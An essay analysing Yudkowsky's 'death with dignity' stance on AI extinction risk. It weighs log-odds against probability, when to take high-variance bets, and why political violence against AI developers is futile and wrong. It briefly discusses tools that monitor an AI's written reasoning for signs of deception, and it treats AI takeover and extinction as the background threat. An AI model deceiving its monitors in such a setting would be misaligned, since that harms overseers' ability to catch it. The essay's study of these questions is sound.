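Compared with the sure 0.5%, winning the lottery doubles the odds and gains one bit, while losing cuts them to a fifth and loses 2.3 bits. In percentage points, winning adds 0.5 and losing subtracts only 0.4. The two measures rank the options differently because log-odds are concave at low probabilities (the commenter wrote "convex" by mistake), so each extra percentage point adds less than the one before. Above 50%, log-odds are convex, and the same person would accept bad gambles. For example, they would prefer an even lottery between 99% and 99.9% to a sure 99.5%, although the lottery's average is only 99.45%.

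Someone who maximises average log-odds would also avoid some information. Suppose they put the chance of survival at 0.55%, and a study will tell them, with equal probability, that the chance is really 0.1% or 1%. The study does no harm and might show them what to work on. But it lowers their expected log-odds by 0.8 bits, so if it had no practical use, they would prefer to stop it.

Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to a bet that has a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it. Staking everything has the highest expected value each time, but a gambler who does so ten times in a row has a 99.9% chance of going bankrupt. Staking about 2% of their money each time maximises the average logarithm of their wealth, and over many bets it almost always leaves them richer than staking everything would. Yudkowsky argued that playing for log-odds makes sense in the same way, provided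 that there are more chances to multiply the odds later, there are no later chances to add a lump of probability all at once, and the gains eventually reach a level where further ones are worth less.

The last condition is easy to overlook. In the table, someone chooses between the sure 0.5% and the lottery, and later work multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the outcome.

| Later work multiplies the odds by | Survival after the sure 0.5% | Survival after the lottery |
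|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.50% | 0.55% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| 200 | 50.1% | 41.8% |

If later work achieves little, the lottery is better and log-odds give the wrong answer. But if later work multiplies the odds by 200, the sure option is better because it leads to a 50% chance of survival. Winning the lottery leads to 67%, which is not much higher, and losing leads to only 17%.

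However, someone who expects that much progress is not very pessimistic. The critic who raised the lottery pointed out that anyone who expects repeated gains in log-odds should raise their estimate now. If they are sure that the odds of survival will grow 200-fold from 0.5%, they should already put the chance of survival at about 50%.

But the large improvement only has to be possible. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a surprise will multiply the odds by 200, and that otherwise nothing changes. The overall chance of survival is then 1.00% with the sure option and 0.96% with the lottery. Caution is therefore right even for someone who puts survival at 1%, provided that much of their hope rests on a big surprise and that a loss now would still reduce their chances when the surprise came. Yudkowsky placed his hope in surprises, so his rule fits his own beliefs fairly well. A pessimist who expects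 no such surprise should maximise the probability of survival instead.

Measuring progress in log-odds can also lead people to work on the wrong problem when the estimate is uncertain. The person in the earlier example gives 90% credence to a hopeless view and 10% to a more hopeful one. For them, a project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds only if the hopeless view is right earns, on average, nine times as much dignity as one that adds 0.1 only if the hopeful view is right. But the first project adds less than half as much to the overall chance of survival.

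Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion that people should aim to raise the absolute probability of survival over the long term. They should pursue dignity, measured in log-odds, only in the short term, until the chance of survival has left the flat bottom of the success curve. One commenter compared this to training a game-playing program with rewards for clearing levels or picking up key items, even though the aim is to win the game. Used this way, dignity can keep a person working from day to day, but choosing between risky projects still requires estimating how each would change *p*.

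### When to work hardest

Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, where extra effort would improve the odds most. He had borrowed against his future to do it and burned himself out to some degree, which he did not regret. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard, reasoning that nobody can work at their limit all the time and that some times matter more than others.

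This advice follows from the shape of the success curve. Dignity alone would not support it, because each bit of dignity counts the same at every point on the scale, so someone who cared only about dignity would have no reason to work harder in one year than in another.

The advice is hard to apply because nobody knows when the steep part will come. Some work, such as learning to read a model's internal states, has to start years before anyone needs it. Estimates can also rise, as MIRI's estimate of the chance of a halt did after the public reaction in 2023. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, that rise justified more effort, but people who had exhausted themselves earlier would have had less to give.

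### Honesty and composure

The post also rejects lying about how much hope there is, whether to keep people calm or to raise money. If an unexpected opportunity appeared, people would have to believe one another quickly to use it, and they would have no reason to believe someone who had spent years deceiving them. In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky had already described people who urged him to lie about advanced AI to win support, and complained that they ignored the risks. A liar has to protect the lie from every fact that might expose it, and from every method of finding such facts.

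Yudkowsky also advised against public displays of panic, because they lead others to associate the belief with people who cannot control themselves. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he said that he dislikes drama, does not treat the end of the world as a story about himself, and has simply decided to stay sane. He doubted that many readers could copy him. One commenter thought he had missed the harder problem, which is that people whose sense of purpose depends on the world continuing may not know what a sane response would be.

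Candour can also put people off. One reader of the 2022 post had a brother who dismissed the whole subject because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult-like following. Others replied that far fewer people would have taken the danger seriously without Yudkowsky. Later events mostly support this reply, since MIRI's bleakest public statements reached a larger audience than MIRI had expected.

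A graver worry was that people who believed Yudkowsky might do something desperate. He considered this in 2022 and decided to speak anyway, because he had tried for some time not to alarm people and it had not seemed to help. He also thought that if humanity survived, it would be partly because people had talked openly about the danger.

### Violence and other desperate acts

Four years later, somebody attacked the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with an incendiary weapon. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported that a suspect had been charged with attempted murder and arson, but found no clear trend of AI-related violence. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It said that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two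 years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky argued that pessimism gives people less reason to break moral rules. Someone might be tempted to commit a terrible act if it would save the world, but the act would achieve nothing if the world is going to end anyway. He wrote that this made him a relatively safe person to be around.

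Three days after the attack, Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that violence could not work. If the head of an AI laboratory tried to shut it down, the owners would appoint somebody else. If a company closed, its competitors would hire its researchers and buy its chips. Closing 5% of the world's AI research would delay extinction a little, but it would not save 5% of the world's people. He thought that only a ban in every country could prevent extinction, and that governments would have to enforce it through rules that everyone can learn and obey. Violence by individuals frightens the public and the politicians whose support a ban would need.

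He compared a desperate campaigner to a parent whose child has cancer. Killing puppies will not cure the child, however sure the parent is of the diagnosis. One commenter thought the comparison unfair, because an attacker presumably believes the victim is helping to cause the danger. But the attacker still has to show that removing one person would change the outcome.

Some readers of the 2022 post were willing to break rules for very small gains. One wrote that results matter, not effort, and that rule-breaking strategies were worth adopting for a gain of one in 100,000. The commenter hoped for more time, in which something might go right. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was to do the bad thing and then, even if it worked, almost certainly die anyway.

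A slight drop in the chance of a halt would cancel a gain that small. In the earlier starting case, each percentage point taken off the chance of a halt lowers the chance of survival by 0.38 of a point. An act that raised the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would therefore do net harm if it also lowered the chance of a halt by more than about one in 38,000. Nobody can measure an effect of that size, so the commenter could not have known whether such an act would help or hurt. When many people judge such acts separately, the one who acts will tend to be the one who has most overestimated the benefit.

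Yudkowsky also claimed that statistics favour nonviolent movements. A commenter who had reviewed the research cited a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause modestly, by a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest had no clear effect, with a slightly negative estimate and a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12. Another commenter objected that such experiments don't measure violent groups' power to intimidate, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish results in favour of violence. The experiments are weak evidence about what governments do, but they don't support the idea that an attack would win people over.

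### If breaking the rules would work

Almost all of this argues that violence would be futile, and that reasoning would no longer apply if some violent act could prevent extinction. According to one commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, when people asked Yudkowsky whether he was saying that terrorism would be worthwhile if it worked, he said no and pointed them to an older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008).

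The essay's argument is about what a person can know. Yudkowsky suggested that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are breaking rules for everyone's benefit when they are serving themselves. If so, the feeling that a terrible act is justified is poor evidence that it is. Suppose such an act would be justified in one of every 1,000 cases in which somebody considers it, and that people recognise 90% of the justified cases but wrongly approve of 5% of the others. Then fewer than 2% of the acts that seem justified really are. These numbers are invented, but when real exceptions are rare, even a fairly reliable judge can be wrong nearly every time they conclude that an act is justified.

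A philosopher can reply by stipulating that the act is certain to work. Yudkowsky considered answering that no human could ever be that certain, but called this a dodge because such choices can arise in the real world. He thought people should follow the rules because they do better that way than by trusting their own calculations, not because the rules are right in themselves.

*Ethical Injunctions* describes a real case from the Second World War, in which Norwegian saboteurs sank a civilian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman had caught them on board but let them go because they said they were escaping the Gestapo. They decided not to warn him, and 18 people died. Yudkowsky could not bring himself to condemn them, although he thought Germany would very probably not have built a bomb anyway. Cases like this kept him from endorsing rules that bind in every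 possible situation. But if he is right about the German programme, the case also supports his warning, because the deaths did not prevent a German bomb.

The philosopher Michael Walzer has given the best-known defence of an exception, arguing that a country fighting a just war may deliberately attack civilians in a "supreme emergency". His example was Britain's bombing of German cities when it seemed the only way to hold off a Nazi victory. According to *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011), the attacks must be necessary to avoid a defeat that is imminent and morally disastrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes Walzer as ruling out such acts when "anything less than the ongoingness of the community is at stake". The exception is also not a form of retaliation, since the Nazis' own attacks on civilians play no part in the argument,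 as Benbaji notes in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*.

Human extinction is a large enough disaster to qualify, and someone who thinks it is a few years away might call it imminent. But an attack on an AI company would still fail the test of necessity, because it would not prevent the disaster and lawful ways of seeking a halt remain open. Walzer was also stricter with non-state groups. Primoratz reports that Walzer came to think terrorism by such groups might be justified against a threat of genocide, but that no recent terrorists had faced one.

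Others reject the exception altogether. According to Primoratz's *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, some just war theorists hold that the protection of civilians is absolute. Primoratz himself condemns the bombing of German cities as an atrocity. Mowshowitz took the same view of violence over AI in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), writing that it "would be immoral even if it were effective".

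If an act were certain to succeed, Yudkowsky's position would give no firm reason to refrain from it, so his position is weaker than Mowshowitz's in that imagined case. In real cases, his position is stronger than the argument from futility alone, because even if an act would work, the person considering it would be in the same position as the many others who were just as sure and were wrong.

### Whether the phrase means surrender

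In the most prominent reply to the 2022 post, a reader accepted that the odds might be terrible but rejected the slogan. They said that helping humanity to "die with dignity" felt like giving up, and that they would never fight as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted. But under the post's definition, anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity, and accepting death calmly would do nothing for the log-odds. Still, many people who encounter a slogan never read its definition. Another reader suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the reasoning unchanged.

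Bensinger answered that some people lose touch with reality if they insist on hope, while others stop working if they give it up. He advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked, and said he would not recommend "death with dignity" to everyone doing good work on the problem.

The comments support him, although commenters are hardly a representative sample. One reader said the post and a report on the state of alignment research had shown them that nobody knew what to do. That reader set aside four days to see whether they could make progress on the problem themselves. Another said they had realised they could not leave the problem to the experts. Others found the post demoralising, and one said that seeing so many people approve of it made them feel as if they were going crazy.

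The phrase "death with dignity" has stayed in circulation longer than the explanation of it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the legal and security publication *Lawfare*, opens with MIRI's April Fool's announcement. By 2025 MIRI was asking governments to halt the development of superintelligence, but the first thing new readers learned about it from the review was that it had once announced a plan to "die with dignity".

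## Planning for the cases in which success is possible

Some readers accepted Yudkowsky's pessimism but wanted a less bleak way to think about it. Within about a week, Ladish (2022) offered one in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, which borrows a rule from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a possible event, however unlikely, that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should identify their outs and play as if one of them will happen, because moves that only limit the damage nearly always end in defeat. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but found the new name much more motivating.

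The best-known example comes from a semifinal at Pro Tour Honolulu, a professional tournament. Snyder's *Char To The Face* describes Craig Jones close to losing the fifth game against Olivier Ruel. Ruel had seven life points, and a player with none left loses. Jones held Char, a spell that deals four damage to a creature or a player. The cautious move was to kill one of Ruel's creatures and perhaps last a little longer. Jones aimed the spell at Ruel instead, which made sense only if his next card could deal the remaining three damage. He drew Lightning Helix, which deals exactly three. MTGGoldfish's *epic moments in professional magic* credits him with "playing to his only outs".

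Suppose that four of the 40 cards left in his deck would have won him the game. Jones had a one in ten chance of winning and a nine in ten chance of losing slightly sooner than necessary, which in a tournament is no worse than losing later.

### When the hopeless cases can be ignored

Let *A* and *B* be two possible acts, and let *W* stand for the winnable cases, those in which success is still possible. Δ(*W*) is how much better *A* does than *B*, on average, in the winnable cases, and Δ(not *W*) is the same difference in all the others. The difference in expected value between the two acts is

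*P(W)·Δ(W) + P(not W)·Δ(not W)*

Planning only for the winnable cases means looking only at Δ(*W*). This is safe if the second term is close to zero compared with the first. In Jones's game it was exactly zero, so the better move was the same whether the right card had a 10% or a 0.1% chance of turning up. When the second term isn't zero, a low *P(W)* matters a great deal, because it shrinks the first term and gives the second almost its full weight.

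Research that does no harm if it turns out to be useless comes close to Jones's situation. Suppose a researcher is building tools that check an AI's written reasoning for signs of deception. The tools will work only if advanced models keep reasoning in readable text, which the researcher thinks has a 5% chance. If the tools would raise the chance of survival by 0.02 percentage points in that case, the project raises it by 0.001 percentage points overall. If the assumption is false, the researcher has wasted some time and money but hasn't made anyone less safe. The second term does matter, though, if the researcher could have done something useful in the other 95% of cases.

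A campaign to frighten the public could do harm if governments respond badly. In a 2021 online discussion that MIRI published, a participant asked Yudkowsky whether widespread fear could make every AI project harder to run. He replied that officials might channel the fear into building their own AGI first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that fear leads to restrictions on everybody, which adds 5 points to the chance of survival, and a 90% chance that it leads to a government race, which takes away 1 point. The expected gain is 0.5 points and the expected loss is 0.9, so the campaign does net harm. A campaigner who planned only for the good case would count only the 5-point gain. MIRI has since campaigned for a specific international agreement, which makes officials less likely to conclude that they should build AGI first, but doesn't remove the risk.

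A plan can offer the best available chance of success and still cause too much hardship to be worth carrying out. One commenter on Ladish's post pointed out that the worst win in a game is better than the best loss, so a player can ignore every other consequence. Outside games, people might accept great hardship to raise the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, but not to raise it by 0.02.

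### One assumption after another

Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of reasoning in the "death with dignity" post. He imagined someone with a clever scheme who wants to act as if it will work, because otherwise everybody is dead. In his experience, such people go on to assume away each new obstacle they meet, reasoning that if it is real, everyone is doomed anyway.

Suppose a plan depends on five assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all of them are true falls from 20% with one assumption to 4% with two and about 0.03% with five. Even if the plan were certain to succeed when all five were true, it would add only about 0.03 percentage points to the chance of survival. A project that added 0.1 points without needing any of the assumptions would be worth about three times as much.

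Yudkowsky's rule was that an argument from expected value could justify at most one such assumption, ever. Counting assumptions is too crude, because three independent assumptions at 50% each have a 12.5% chance of all being true, while a single assumption may have only a 1% chance. Assumptions that tend to be true together also lower the overall probability less. If the first of five has a 20% chance of being true, but its truth would raise each of the other four to 80%, the chance that all five are true is about 8%. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people don't notice how many assumptions they have made, and the rule makes more sense as protection against that mistake.

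Yudkowsky also thought that first impressions of feasibility are far too optimistic. If a scheme seemed certain to work in theory, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and if it seemed to have a 40% chance, he would give it 0%. He compared alignment to rocketry and computer security, where surprises usually make things worse. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, objected that Yudkowsky often becomes pessimistic about all research on a technique because one version of it fails. Christiano argued that future researchers can choose the details, so a critic has to consider the best version they might find. This is a good defence of research programmes, which can change course after a failure, but a much weaker defence of a scheme that its planners can try only once.

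Yudkowsky's deepest objection was that the people in a surviving world would not have bet everything on a particular piece of luck. He expected them to have kept working on the problem as they actually saw it, until some part of their picture turned out to be wrong in their favour. Christiano rejects much of Yudkowsky's case for doom but agrees with him here, because even if alignment turns out to be easy, someone who assumed so in advance would probably have been wrong about why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy, split equally among 20 possible reasons. A plan that relies on one of those reasons has a 0.5% chance of being the right plan.

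A commenter on Christiano's post thought it was fine to focus on some of the easier cases and make sure people survive in those, as long as the assumptions weren't absurd. Christiano also thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier cases, although his own research deals with cases in which almost everything goes wrong. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how narrow a set of cases a planner can safely pick.

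The easiest cases may also need the least help. *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* argues against acting as if alignment is easy, and starts by multiplying the probability of each case by the value people can gain in it. Someone might give 10% credence to a world where alignment is easy and survival is 95% likely, and 90% to a world where it is hard and survival is 1% likely. Raising the log-odds of survival by 0.1 in the easy world adds about 0.05 percentage points to their overall chance of survival, while the same increase in the hard world adds about 0.09. If equal effort moves the log-odds equally in both, this person should work on the hard world, even though they expect to lose there. If survival in the easy world were 50% likely, they should work on the easy world instead.

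### Outs that nobody has thought of

Several commenters on Ladish's post thought the analogy was dangerous because a Magic player knows which cards are in their deck, while nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. People might mistake a hopeless plan for an out, or damage real outs they had never noticed.

Suppose there are ten independent ways to survive, each with a 1% chance of working, so the overall chance of survival is 9.6%. A group that knows about only two of them finds a plan that doubles the chance of one but lowers the chance of each of the eight unknown ones by a quarter. The group calculates that its plan adds almost one percentage point to the chance of survival, but the plan actually lowers it to 8.7%. The group correctly estimated the plan's effect on the ways it knew about, but it treated every other case as already lost, so it didn't count the harm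 the plan did there.

Another commenter noted that in complicated games, one of the outs is often that the next few turns will go less badly than the player fears, and the best way to play for that is to make ordinary sensible moves. Similarly, Häggström's *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* lists several ways humanity might survive, including that AI progress levels off by itself, as fast growth eventually tends to, although Häggström sees no strong reason to expect this soon. If it did level off, a desperate plan that assumed continued rapid progress could waste that opportunity.

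When more people look for outs, they also find more of them. One commenter imagined 100 people without shared leadership all following Ladish's advice, and expected them to work at cross purposes. For instance, one group might believe that a careful company can make its AI safe if it keeps a long lead, and therefore urge researchers to keep their results secret. Another might believe that every developer needs the same safety methods, and therefore publish everything it can. Either plan might work alone, but together they could leave the careful company with no lead and the other developers with only half the methods.

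Ladish conceded that outs are very hard to find and that he didn't know of any. He wrote that someone in that position should spend their time looking for them, whether they are alignment strategies that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would allow more time. He worried less about dangerous plans than about people giving up on making good ones. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that they were less motivated because Yudkowsky constantly insisted that every plan would fail.

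Ladish's critic replied that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so the slogan could do net harm even if it misled very few people. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash, destructive plans are usually bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example offers little reassurance, because the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

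### Steps that a successful plan would need

Ladish's main defence was to distinguish convenient assumptions from things that must go right for people to survive. He expected any successful plan to need several things to go right. It seemed legitimate to him to work on one of them, even if the other parts of the plan would probably not be ready in time.

Suppose a plan needs three independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success, so the whole plan has a 0.1% chance. A team that raises its own step to 20% raises the plan's chance to 0.2%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points. A team that assumes the other two steps will succeed would believe the same research added 10 points. If the research also sped up dangerous AI and lowered the chance of survival by other routes by 1 point, the first team would stop because the harm outweighs its estimated gain, but the second would carry on.

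Working on a step that every successful plan needs is much safer than betting on one plan, because it helps whichever plan turns out to be right. But very few steps are that general. Even a reliable test for deception in AI systems might not be needed for a permanent halt to AI development to succeed. The best a planner can usually do is choose steps that many plans share and check that they don't obstruct the other plans.

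### Preparing for an unknown surprise

Yudkowsky's alternative was to prepare for a favourable surprise without guessing what it would be. The aim is to build capacities that people would need to take advantage of almost any such surprise. A commenter on Ladish's post compared this to a programmer tidying code without knowing where the bugs are.

General preparation can be worth more than preparation for one specific surprise, even if it helps less in each case. Suppose there are five possible surprises, each with a 1% chance of happening, and people would currently have a 10% chance of making use of any one that happened. Preparing for one specific surprise might raise that to 60% for that surprise, which would add 0.5 percentage points to the overall chance of success. A general capacity that raised it to only 25% for all five would add 0.75 percentage points, and might also help with a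 sixth surprise that nobody had imagined.

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky most wanted the ability to run sizeable machine-learning projects with trustworthy staff and without publishing the results. He expected that even a miraculous alignment idea would take time to apply. If earlier results were public, a competitor might be only three months behind, and the developers would have no time to use the idea. Companies would therefore have to start keeping results private well before anyone knew a breakthrough was coming.

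He suggested that Anthropic could let him work with five particular employees, isolated from the rest of the company, or that DeepMind could set up a protected group whose members kept their work secret even from most colleagues. He doubted that 150 employees could keep a secret, since some would talk about it over a beer and others might steal the code in a crisis. Researchers also had strong reasons to publish, because publishing brought them status and higher salaries. He didn't expect them all to act against their interests, so he wanted companies to pay and promote people who kept discoveries to themselves.

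Secrecy can also backfire, because outsiders cannot easily check a closed project. If its members are less careful than they seemed, they can make dangerous progress without anyone noticing. A closed team is therefore a general capacity only to the extent that someone can tell whom to trust.

People also need to think clearly enough to recognise a lucky break and act on it. One commenter preferred "death with dignity" to Ladish's slogan for this reason. If the best chance comes just before someone builds AGI, leaders who have already come to terms with the danger will do better than leaders who are panicking about it for the first time.

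Working relations with governments could be useful after many kinds of surprise, from a new technical method to a sudden willingness to cooperate. Yudkowsky thought national security officials might be able to persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code would be as bad as launching a full nuclear attack. He wasn't sure this was possible, and he asked people to consult him before trying because he thought such approaches could easily go wrong.

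When MIRI published the discussion, Yudkowsky added a warning, suggested by Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling because people who think it impossible won't try. The probability of a winnable case can therefore depend on how many people prepare for it, whereas a Magic player's beliefs don't affect the order of the cards in the deck.

### Both approaches in 2026

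The writer Zvi Mowshowitz now takes a position close to Yudkowsky's, in different words. According to Labenz in *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz sees no low-risk path. He thinks the best available course until the next major "warning shot" (an accident or near miss that changes public opinion) is to moderate the race between developers, give alignment research more time, and combine several layers of defence. These measures would be useful even if no warning shot came.

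The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has instead described a hopeful case in detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the group's plan a wish list and a road map, in contrast to its earlier predictions. Writing the plan is quite safe by the test above. Governments will have a proposal to start from if politics changes suddenly, and otherwise the group will have lost little except its time. Acting as though governments had already agreed to the plan would be far riskier.

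TsviBT's *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) makes the most explicit recent use of Ladish's idea. It argues that outs are scarce and that making humans more intelligent is one of them. Reprogenetics means choosing or editing the genes of future children. TsviBT hopes that some of those children would grow up able to solve alignment or find another way to avoid extinction, but admits that the method is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. A pause would make it more useful by giving the children time to grow up.

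TsviBT's case for starting now rests on the chance that AGI takes much longer. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it has not arrived already, and that reprogenetics would eventually make the world safe. If faster work brought that moment forward from year 50 to year 40, it would prevent extinction in the cases where AGI would have arrived in between. Their probability is

*0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5.2%*

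With a 10% chance each year, the gain is still about 1 percentage point, which would be excellent for a small field. But at 20% a year it falls to about 0.01 percentage points, and the current pace of AI progress makes a high figure more plausible. The calculation also assumes that the plan works and that people can speed it up by a decade. It is also uncertain whether the work would be harmless if it failed, because TsviBT deliberately leaves aside how more intelligent humans might increase the danger from AI, for example by building it sooner.

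## High-variance bets

Reprogenetics is a high-variance bet. An organisation with good prospects would usually avoid such a project because it will probably fail, but one that expects to lose anyway has a reason to prefer it.

Suppose success requires a score above 3, and a plan's possible scores follow a bell curve. A safe plan with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 succeeds 0.13% of the time. A risky plan with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 succeeds 6.7% of the time. Even if taking the risk lowers the mean to −1, the risky plan succeeds 2.3% of the time, about 17 times as often as the safe one. Its mean would have to fall to −3 before the two plans were equally likely to succeed.

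| Score needed | Safe plan (mean 0, spread 1) | Risky plan (mean 0, spread 2) | Costly risky plan (mean −1, spread 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 69% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 6 | almost 0 | 0.13% | 0.02% |

A side that is ahead, and needs only −1, does better with the safe plan because extra spread makes it more likely to miss that target. The bottom row, which matters to the most pessimistic, has a target so far away that the risky plan is over a million times as likely to succeed as the safe one, but the risky plan raises the chance of success by only 0.13 percentage points.

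The logistic success curve leads to the same conclusion. Below 50% it is convex, so a gain in log-odds raises the probability of success by more than an equal loss lowers it. For example, a bet might have an even chance of multiplying or dividing the odds of success by ten. Someone who starts at 1% ends up at 9.2% or 0.1%, which averages 4.6%. The same bet takes someone who starts at 99% to 99.9% or 90.8%, which lowers their average to 95.4%.

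### Gamblers, hockey coaches and hungry lizards

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who bets at even money until she reaches a target sum or has nothing left. If she is more likely to lose each bet than to win it, no strategy gives her a better chance of reaching the target than "bold play", which means staking everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. For example, a gambler with $10 who needs $80 might bet on red at a roulette table, where she wins 18 times in 38. By the formulas in Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must*, she succeeds 10.6% of the time with bold play and 0.04% of the time with $1 bets.

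When the odds favour a gambler, small bets are best, however far she is from her goal. If she has $10, needs $80 and has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet, she succeeds about 98% of the time by betting $1 at a time, but only 22% of the time by staking everything on each bet. Being far behind therefore doesn't justify large bets by itself, though a deadline can. If she can place only three bets, she has to stake everything on each, whatever the odds, because nothing else turns $10 into $80. Someone who thinks alignment research makes steady progress but will run out of time is in a similar position. They would have much less reason to make risky bets if a halt removed the deadline.

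According to *Continuous-Time Red and Black*, a player who has no deadline and can keep adjusting the gamble has the best chance of reaching the target by maximising μ/σ², where μ is the average rate of gain and σ measures how much the results vary. More variation therefore helps the player when μ is negative, because it brings the ratio closer to zero, and hurts when μ is positive.

The target may also get harder to reach, since more capable AI could be harder to align. In *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, Chen et al. discuss a gambler whose target keeps growing. They report a proof that bold play is still best when bets pay even money and the odds are against her.

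Playing boldly need not mean risking everything at once. A roulette player with $50 who needs $80 would stake $30 under ordinary bold play. Siegrist describes another strategy, in which the player gambles only with the $10 she has above half the target and risks the other $40 only if she loses the $10. Both strategies succeed 59% of the time. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) proves that when the casino limits the size of each bet, the largest permitted bet is sometimes a mistake under some limits. After a loss, a slightly smaller bet can leave her needing three more wins to reach the target instead of four. A funder of AI safety work might similarly look for bold projects that leave enough money and goodwill for another attempt.

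A losing ice hockey team can make a well-known high-variance bet by swapping its goalkeeper for an extra attacker. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) calculated when a coach should do this. In each ten seconds, the swap raises the team's chance of scoring from 0.65% to 1.97% and the opponents' chance from 0.65% to 4.30%, so on average it makes the score worse. But losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, and over the final minute the swap raises the chance of scoring next, and so tying the game, from about 4% to 10%. Asness and Brown recommend the swap with 6 minutes and 10 seconds left for a team one goal down, and with 13 minutes left for a team two down. Coaches usually wait until the last minute or so. Even if the extra attacker were 25% less likely to produce a goal, a team one goal down should make the swap with about four minutes left.

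Fear of criticism may explain some of this caution. Chicago Booth Review's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* reports that investment chiefs face sharp criticism when an unconventional choice disappoints, even if it improved the expected balance of risk and return. In *Harnessing Uncertainty*, Flores makes a similar complaint about Magic players. He praises the champion Jon Finkel for adding a weak, odd card to his deck against an opponent he didn't think he could beat by normal play. Finkel lost the match, but Flores judged the decision by the reasons for it. Flores still thinks conventional play is right most of the time. If funders judge AI safety projects by whether they worked, even researchers who expect to lose will choose conventional projects, because a conventional failure harms a career less than an unusual one.

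Some animals also take more risks when they are short of food. Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, gave 46 lizards repeated choices between a dish that always held two mealworms and a dish that held none or four with equal probability. Lizards with daily feeding trials chose the constant dish 9.9 times on average and the variable one 7.3 times. Lizards that went 48 hours without food between trial days chose the constant dish 7.5 times on average and the variable one 10 times. In theory, an animal that needs three mealworms to survive will starve if it chooses the constant dish, but has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the variable one.

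Those preferences were modest, and the wider evidence is weaker. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* reports that an extensive literature gives the theory only weak support, and *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* calls the evidence mixed. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a revised theory in which an animal with very low reserves should again be indifferent to risk. This matches the bottom row of the table, where neither plan is likely to help. The case for taking risks depends on the arithmetic, so it would hold even if no animal behaved this way.

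### When the reasoning applies to AI

People who work on AI safety may have none of the advantages of a hockey coach who pulls the goalie when trailing by one goal late in a game. The coach knows the score and knows that one more goal will tie the game. Losing by a wider margin doesn't matter, and the gamble risks only the team's own result.

Some failures can be much worse than others. Suppose a good future is worth 100, a poor but tolerable one 30, and extinction 0. A safe plan with a 1% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of a tolerable one has an expected value of 13. A bold plan that raises the chance of a good future to 5% but lowers the chance of a tolerable one to 10% has an expected value of 8. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures fell into two sharply separate groups, but rejects that focus because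 people can affect the long-term future in many other ways. Someone who thinks a failed bet could lead to outcomes worse than extinction has even more reason for caution.

The timing of a failure also matters. If a bet brought extinction forward by a year, eight billion people would each lose a year of life. Suppose they would live another 40 years on average if humanity survived. If we count only these people, the bet would have to raise the chance of survival by about 2.5 percentage points to make up for the lost year. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the bet for a much smaller gain.

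Bets on AI can also reduce other people's chances of success. A group that tries to build a safe AI quickly and fails might leave behind a dangerous one for others to copy. Suppose a bet has a 5% chance of success and halves everyone else's chances if it fails. If the others had a combined chance of 1%, the bet raises the total to about 5.5%. If they had a combined chance of 10%, it lowers the total to just under 9.8%. A pessimist who believed the first estimate would therefore think the bet excellent, while a slightly more hopeful person who believed the second would think the pessimist was putting their prospects at risk.

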